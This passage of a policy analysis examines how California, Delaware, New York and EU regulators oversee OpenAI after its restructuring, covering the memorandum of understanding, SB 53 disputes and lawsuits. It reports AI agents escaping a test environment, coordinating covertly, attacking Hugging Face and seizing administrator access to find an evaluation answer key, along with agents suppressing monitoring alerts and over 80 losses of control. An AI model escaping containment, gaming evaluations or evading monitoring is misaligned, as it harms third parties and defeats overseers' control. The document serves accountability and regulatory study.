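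Bonta and Jennings used the review to press OpenAI on other matters. In September 2025 they wrote to its board that the plan "is subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They were worried about chatbots' conversations with children and about reports linking some of these conversations to suicides. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the company had been responsive, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta did not decide on the plan until five weeks later, so OpenAI had a strong reason to be responsive.

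### What OpenAI conceded

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, with nearly the same commitments. Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The most important concession is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the board of OpenAI's new company to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and says it "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The board of a public benefit corporation normally balances its mission against profit. The stricter rule suits officials who are not AI specialists, because they can investigate directors' reasons without judging the technical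 merits of a decision. An email proposing to skip a safety test to launch before a competitor would be strong evidence of a breach, whatever the test would have found.

However, the rule only stops directors from basing decisions on one kind of reason and does not require any particular level of safety. Directors who sincerely believe the world is better off with OpenAI in the lead can defend a quick release as serving the mission, and a quick release will often be profitable too. The nonprofit also has a financial interest, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

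The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who review OpenAI's safety practices, stayed with the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and OpenAI had to send Bonta the contract. The public has seen neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know exactly which decisions need its approval.

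The agreement also requires some separation between the two boards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but both the nonprofit and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to do so and may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

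The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts does not count. Bonta can demand more information and hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. He must also receive advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the agreement does not specify how many days in advance.

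### Information, contact and remedies

These notice rules are the most precise part of the agreement, and most of them cover corporate transactions, which a charity regulator already knows how to assess. The terms through which officials would learn about AI safety are much looser. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly "and more frequently as needed", and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Before each meeting, OpenAI must work with the office to provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The company must also publish a progress report at least once a year.

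California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI agreed that "disputes arising under this MOU will be resolved by the Superior Court" in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". The agreement sets no fine for a breach, no deadline for correcting one, and no smaller penalty that officials could impose without a court. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, it provides for conversation at the base and a lawsuit near the top, but none of the steps in between.

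Bonta also made his promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. This gave the company a strong reason to be honest during the review. The condition is much less useful now, because a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars.

The agreement's most serious omission is that it does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents. British banks must tell their regulator about significant control failures as soon as they learn of them. OpenAI could argue that it provides "timely information", as the agreement puts it, by waiting until the next quarterly meeting. Officials have no general right to see internal test results or the safety committee's minutes, and they can charge OpenAI for experts only when reviewing a corporate transaction. Nor does OpenAI have to keep its safety teams or warn anyone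 before weakening its safety policy. If the agreement had included these requirements, a lawyer with no technical training could have checked whether OpenAI met most of them.

### The first year, term by term

By early September 2026, ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) had compared each commitment with the public record. The coalition opposes the restructuring, but it marked OpenAI as compliant or presumably compliant on most points. The table also includes an appointment OpenAI announced soon afterwards.

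| Commitment | Public record | What remained in dispute or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit kept its special shares and its power to appoint directors | Whether a board with nearly the same members exercises that control |
| Mission alone governs safety decisions | The rule is in the company's charter | Whether directors followed it |
| Safety committee can halt releases | Its chair testified to two formal requests for a delay | When and why; what staff the committee has |
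| Second director on the nonprofit's board only | Appointed 9 September 2026, before the deadline | Whether two such directors out of 11 are enough |
| Annual public report | Not published by early September, when the first was not yet due | What it would say about safety |
| Regular meetings with officials | Nothing public | How often they met and what they discussed |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event that required it | Whether a stock market listing would require it |

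The best evidence that the safety committee does something is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI and Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. Because he was under oath, his testimony is stronger evidence than a press statement. But the coalition does not know what the committee found or when the delays happened, so the delays may predate the agreement. The public also learned about them from a private lawsuit rather than through anything the attorneys general had negotiated.

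It is less clear whether the committee can investigate on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company, though the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant that the nonprofit has no oversight role. The agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many people work for the committee.

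OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, calls this the bare minimum and possibly a public relations move. That is fair on numbers alone, but a technically weak agency should care a great deal about who fills the seat. Christiano, who also joined the safety committee, can question OpenAI's researchers in a way that Bonta's lawyers can't. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

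Most of the other directors have duties to both the mission and the investors. Two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement. OpenAI can therefore formally meet this requirement while critics reasonably doubt how independent its directors are.

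Critics also object that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the company dropped all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The change appeared in a tax form for 2024 that became public in November 2025. But the agreement protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to OpenAI's mission since the restructuring. The new wording may reflect the company's priorities, but it does not appear to breach the agreement.

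### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the hardest test of the agreement, because it involved decisions about how to evaluate and contain an unreleased model. OpenAI later said that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found ways out of the test environment and communicated over an improvised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents then joined the attack, which lasted more than two days. They copied private code from Hugging Face, and agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. The agents were looking for an answer key to the evaluation, according to a multistate letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent to OpenAI on 4 August.

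OpenAI had other chances to stop this after its engineers misread the agents' traffic in May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's technical report. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company fixed it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI did not realise its models had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and told the police. OpenAI made its own public statement on 21 July.

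Not For Private Gain says the incident raises doubts about whether OpenAI followed the rule that only the mission may guide its safety decisions. The record is better evidence of poor judgement than of a breach of that rule. Staff might have resumed testing to release a model sooner, or because they thought they had fixed the problem. Only the first reason would count against them under the agreement, and no public evidence shows which it was. OpenAI has said that the safety committee will oversee its investigation, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

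The agreement gave Bonta's office little chance of intervening in time. A quarterly meeting between OpenAI's managers and the office was probably due between May and late July, but the company did not understand what its staff had seen, so it could hardly have explained it to a lawyer. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, however minor it seemed, might have led someone to ask why testing was continuing. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He did not say whether the meetings under the agreement had helped.

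### Subpoenas from inside and outside the agreement

Officials who had no agreement with OpenAI also acted, one of them before Bonta. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August over what he called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

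Delaware then issued its own investigative subpoena, as *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November. Delaware has particular reason to examine the agreement itself, because the nonprofit's directors owe their duties under Delaware law. If its investigators obtain the safety committee's minutes, they could learn what the committee knew before the attack and whether commercial pressure affected its decisions. The attorneys general could then intervene if the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties to the mission.

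Alabama's subpoena shows that a state could demand evidence without a negotiated agreement. The agreement may have helped California and Delaware ask better questions, since they knew which committee was responsible and what authority it had. But both states still needed subpoenas, so the quarterly meetings evidently did not tell them everything they wanted to know.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

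AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of deficient safety procedures and misleading statements. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

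California could have brought both claims against a developer that had never signed an agreement with the state. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and Bonta did not mention it in his announcement of the suit, though one of the two named defendants is the nonprofit that signed it. He also did not bring a separate claim under SB 53.

The choice makes sense for an office of lawyers. To prove deception, they can compare what OpenAI told the public about its controls with its own records. A breach of the mission rule would be harder to prove, because they would have to establish why directors made a decision. The nuisance claim is also harder, because the state will probably need technical experts to explain what safeguards would have been reasonable.

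The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count far more violations, for instance by including misleading statements to customers. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

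### More than 80 losses of control

The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint. Bonta's announcement calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which may wrongly suggest that all of them were attacks. An agent can escape its controls without attacking anyone, and nobody has independently confirmed 80 attacks. Some of the cases were serious, if the state is right. For example, it alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

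The published accounts do not say whether OpenAI gave the figure in a meeting under the agreement, in reply to the subpoena or in some other way. If OpenAI volunteered the number at a quarterly meeting, the agreement gave officials information they could not have found themselves, but if OpenAI gave it only under legal compulsion, the credit belongs to a power Bonta already had rather than to the agreement.

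The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated. The California Attorney General says OpenAI "has failed to answer the detailed questions our office has asked" about the incidents. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wrote in the complaint that the full extent of the violations was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". A year earlier he had praised OpenAI as responsive. The change could be due to the loss of leverage after approval or to ordinary legal caution, since a company under investigation has good reason to let its lawyers check every answer.

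OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI developer had found the same problem and that the state seemed to be targeting only OpenAI. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to deal with the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to engage "constructively" with Bonta's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on safety. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside assessors would examine its models and safeguards.

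Pusateri has a point about other developers, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Even Not For Private Gain notes this, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But Pusateri's point does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls.

Bonta's complaint about transparency may lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents, because it draws on information OpenAI disclosed. His most striking figure came from the company, and the complaint also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A regulator can reduce the incentive to undercount by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents a firm reports, but the agreement with OpenAI makes no such distinction.

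### What the agreement changed

The attorneys general most clearly prevented OpenAI's plan of December 2024. Without them, OpenAI might have removed the nonprofit from control of the business, and the safety committee would then have had no power over the business from outside the company. The two officials were not solely responsible for the change, since others were also pressing OpenAI at the time. But both states say their involvement led to it, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to make it unprompted. Most of this benefit came from the threat of an objection and would have existed even with a much shorter agreement.

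The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face or give officials a reliable way to learn about the escapes that preceded it, but it has made a few promises easy to enforce. If OpenAI had not appointed a second separate director by late October 2026, Bonta could have proved the breach with a list of board members. It would be harder for him to prove that the nonprofit lacked the resources it "reasonably requires" or that a director had thought about profit.

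Some critics want Bonta to use the authority he reserved. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of Economic Security California called on him to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI" before the company sells shares to the public. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI reportedly plans to do this in 2027 or sooner, and wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive. A share sale would not by itself require 21 days' notice to Bonta, but a change of control or a weakening of the nonprofit's special voting rights would.

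However, the share sale could give the attorneys general back some of the leverage they had in 2025. Investors will want to know whether a court might order OpenAI to change how it develops its models, and the company may prefer to settle before it sells them shares. Bonta could then ask for safety terms that the first agreement lacks, such as a report within 72 hours whenever an agent escapes its controls, access to the safety committee's minutes, and a fixed penalty for missing a deadline. His office could enforce all three with its current staff.

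## Laws that require developers to disclose

The agreement between OpenAI and the two attorneys general binds one company, and the public cannot see much of what OpenAI tells officials under it. A disclosure law puts the same duties on all large developers and lets the public read at least some of what they disclose. California passed the first such American law for frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU began enforcing its own rules in August 2026.

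### How disclosure helps officials who cannot judge the content

Officials can use a developer's description of a safety test even if they can't tell whether the test is a good one. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Suppose the plan promises that, before the company releases any model that could help with a cyberattack, an outside team will test the model's safeguards. An official who doesn't know whether that is enough testing can still find out whether the company classed a model as able to help with a cyberattack, whether an outside team tested its safeguards, and whether the test came before the release.

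Publication also lets people outside the agency read the company's disclosures. Suppose a system card contradicts the company's plan on one point, and any careful reader has a 5% chance of noticing. A single official will probably miss it, but if 20 other people read the card too, the chance that somebody notices rises to 66%. The true figure would be lower because readers tend to miss the same things, and none of them can notice a contradiction that appears only in the company's internal records.

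SB 53 also bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. The ban applies beyond the documents the law requires, so it should also cover a blog post or an interview. As under the British duty of openness, officials could prove a breach without proving that the model was dangerous.

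*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, called this general approach "trust but verify". Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and uses their disclosures to inform later laws. The law is much weaker on verification, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

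### California, New York and the EU compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Mainly large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations |
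| Published | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Broadly as in California | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
| Filed confidentially | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports; technical documents on request |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
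| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Power to demand more | None in SB 53 itself; the attorney general can use subpoenas | The department can write further rules | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

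The safety framework that California requires from large developers must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

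Developers can easily change their frameworks. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may not learn that the company dropped a safeguard until a month later. Requiring advance notice would remove this delay, and officials could easily check whether a company had given it.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so only the fourth kind could have required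 OpenAI to report it, and OpenAI could have disputed whether almost every part of that definition applied. Most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI later disclosed to California's attorney general were probably not reportable either.

New York legislators originally passed a broader bill. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a revenue threshold replaced one based on the cost of computing power, and that the penalties were reduced. The table uses the penalty caps Hochul announced in December 2025.

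The remaining differences from California could matter a great deal. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the law. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it already has staff who know how to question a large company in private and follow up on a poor answer. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the department can enforce some parts of the law and the attorney general enforces others. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but only the attorney general can sue.

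The EU's AI Act sets general duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, gives a detailed way to meet them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack would fit the Code's cybersecurity category far better than it would fit anything in SB 53.

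In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

European penalties can also be much larger. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and reaches €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. If a fine of that size were certain to follow discovery, it would by itself have kept the developer in the earlier $100 million example honest.

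### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came from a nonprofit. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The company had already published a safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, which requires extra precautions when a model reaches a "High" level of ability in cyberattacks. Some of these precautions are misalignment safeguards, meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

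OpenAI treated the new model as High. It wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the card with the framework and concluded that the misalignment safeguards were missing.

The group argued that releasing the model without a promised safeguard would breach SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so if OpenAI had activated only some of the safeguards, its statement about activating them might be a second breach. Neither claim depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

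OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that the model lacked this autonomy, but it also said that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

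Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have settled the wording before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, his office had announced no finding, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI is based on other laws.

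If the Midas Project's reading is right, a lawyer could establish a breach from the High classification and the missing safeguards alone. OpenAI's reading would take more expertise to apply, because someone must also decide how autonomous the model was, which even OpenAI cannot measure directly. A company can therefore make its plan much harder to enforce by adding a condition that only a specialist can assess.

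OpenAI's reading of the wording is the weaker part of its defence, because the company explained that reading in the same document that relied on it. It could have avoided the problem by amending the framework, and SB 53 would have allowed it 30 days to publish the change. But the dispute arose partly because OpenAI was cautious and classified the model as High without definitive proof. If it had waited for proof, its safeguards might never have come into question. An attorney general who punishes the breach should not also punish the classification, or other developers will wait for proof before classifying their models as High.

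The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a model released in March, has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment, though nothing shows that the complaint prompted it. After the Hugging Face attack in July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for models its own staff use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

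### Risk tiers that nobody could find

In September the Midas Project made another complaint, which is easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't include these tiers.

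OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber ability, "critical". It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

That may be a fair answer for cyberattacks, where OpenAI seems to have done an equivalent assessment under another name. It is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have broken its own plan. If it assigned them but published no summary, it may have broken the separate duty to summarise its assessments when it releases a model. An official could investigate either possibility by asking for one document, without knowing how to test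 a model for loss of control.

The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. A company of OpenAI's size would not change a release schedule to avoid that, so most of the pressure comes from bad publicity. The publicity was at least about a real danger, since the missing assessments covered the kind of harm that had occurred at Hugging Face two months earlier.

### What the EU AI Office has done with its powers

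The AI Office still prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". When these are not enough, the Office may use its formal powers to request information, evaluate a model, demand safety measures, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model. Together, these steps form a nearly complete version of the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

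The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and dealt with the Office directly, so his date is probably more reliable. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

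One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. Requests like these suit a small office well because an official can see that a summary is missing without understanding how the company trained its model, and can send every company the same letter. The other group of requests concerned security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor their models in use. Judging those answers will take much more skill.

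In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests followed the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed closely match those of August, so it isn't clear whether these requests were new. In December, however, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission had contacted both companies in October specifically about the incidents and asked whether any European organisations were affected.

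*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Italian in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is reasonable for dealing with an attack that has happened but less useful for preventing one, because the Office would gain authority over a test only after the test had gone wrong.

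Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. They said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, so after four months it had no finding or fine against a frontier developer. The office has moved quickly for one that began with letters, but its progress does not yet show that the larger penalties deter anyone. Opening proceedings would also cause political trouble, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

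### How much the disclosures are worth

Companies were becoming less open before these laws took full effect. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, graded 13 developers on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added new indicators and companies, so the fall does not only reflect changes in companies' behaviour. Still, the gap between IBM and the rest suggests that most developers could disclose much more.

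Developers were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and what happens after a model's release. SB 53 requires little disclosure on any of these, apart from the small class of serious incidents. The EU rules require a summary of training data, but the letters to more than 30 companies show that many had not provided one a year after the duty began. The scores also measure only openness, so a developer could score well by disclosing everything about a badly designed test.

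Even a complete and honest framework can be weak, because SB 53 lets the developer choose its content. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" where the danger calls for verified compliance. The Midas Project, which brought the complaints against OpenAI, objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards others grade them against.

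Penalties for breaking a promise can make this worse by encouraging companies to promise less. If a company makes ten precise commitments and has an independent 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. A lawyer would advise replacing "an outside team will test every model" with "we will consider outside testing where appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. The $1 million cap keeps this incentive modest, but raising the penalty without setting minimum standards would strengthen it. New York's financial regulator may be able to counter it by making rules that, for example, require companies to state dates, numbers and the name of the person responsible.

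Someone also has to read what developers file. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not explicitly require it to review their summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Developers send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts both kinds of document from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, with the details combined and the names removed. The public may therefore learn how many serious incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

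Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate its own development. Much of that work would happen on internal systems, and officials may see only the developer's summary of it.

OpenAI asked for stricter rules on 22 August 2026, proposing that SB 53 include clearer duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, so the proposal had little chance of becoming law that year. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws setting up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* presents them as a way to stop companies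 from being the only judges of their own technology.

OpenAI has gone beyond what the law requires. It has published reports on the Hugging Face attack and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, its spokesman told the Associated Press. The public has learned more about losses of control from these disclosures than from SB 53. But OpenAI decides what counts as a loss of control and how much to disclose, and it could stop disclosing. A legal duty to report every escape from a test environment would keep developers reporting after public attention faded, and would apply equally to competitors that have been less forthcoming.

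Employees are the main check on what a company leaves out of its disclosures. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share the complaints with directors at least quarterly. An engineer on another team who noticed a false statement in a system card would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

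### Public disclosure or private supervision

The strongest argument for private supervision is that companies can be more candid with a supervisor than with the public. A bank will tell its supervisor about a weakness that would cause a panic if customers read about it, and an AI developer has good reason not to publish a method for getting past its safeguards. Developers also write system cards for customers, investors, journalists and possibly a court, so they choose wording that is safe for all of them to read, whereas a researcher in a private meeting can admit to being unsure.

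This advantage shrinks if the company expects the conversation to end in a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and the Commission responded by demanding more information and then, reportedly, planning formal proceedings. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen has said that Google DeepMind and Meta also lost control of agents. Neither company appears in accounts of the planned proceedings. This difference may be due to how serious the incidents were, but companies will still notice it when deciding how much to tell the Office next time.

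The need for public scrutiny is an equally clear reason to require disclosure. A small nonprofit found both of the alleged breaches by OpenAI by reading documents on the company's website. If OpenAI had filed the same documents confidentially, the public would have had to trust an official to compare them and act on the result. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory findings were confidential, so hardly any outsiders could ask the supervisors why so many remained unresolved. Publicity lets legislators and journalists see that an agency has not acted, though it can't make the agency act, as the silence over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

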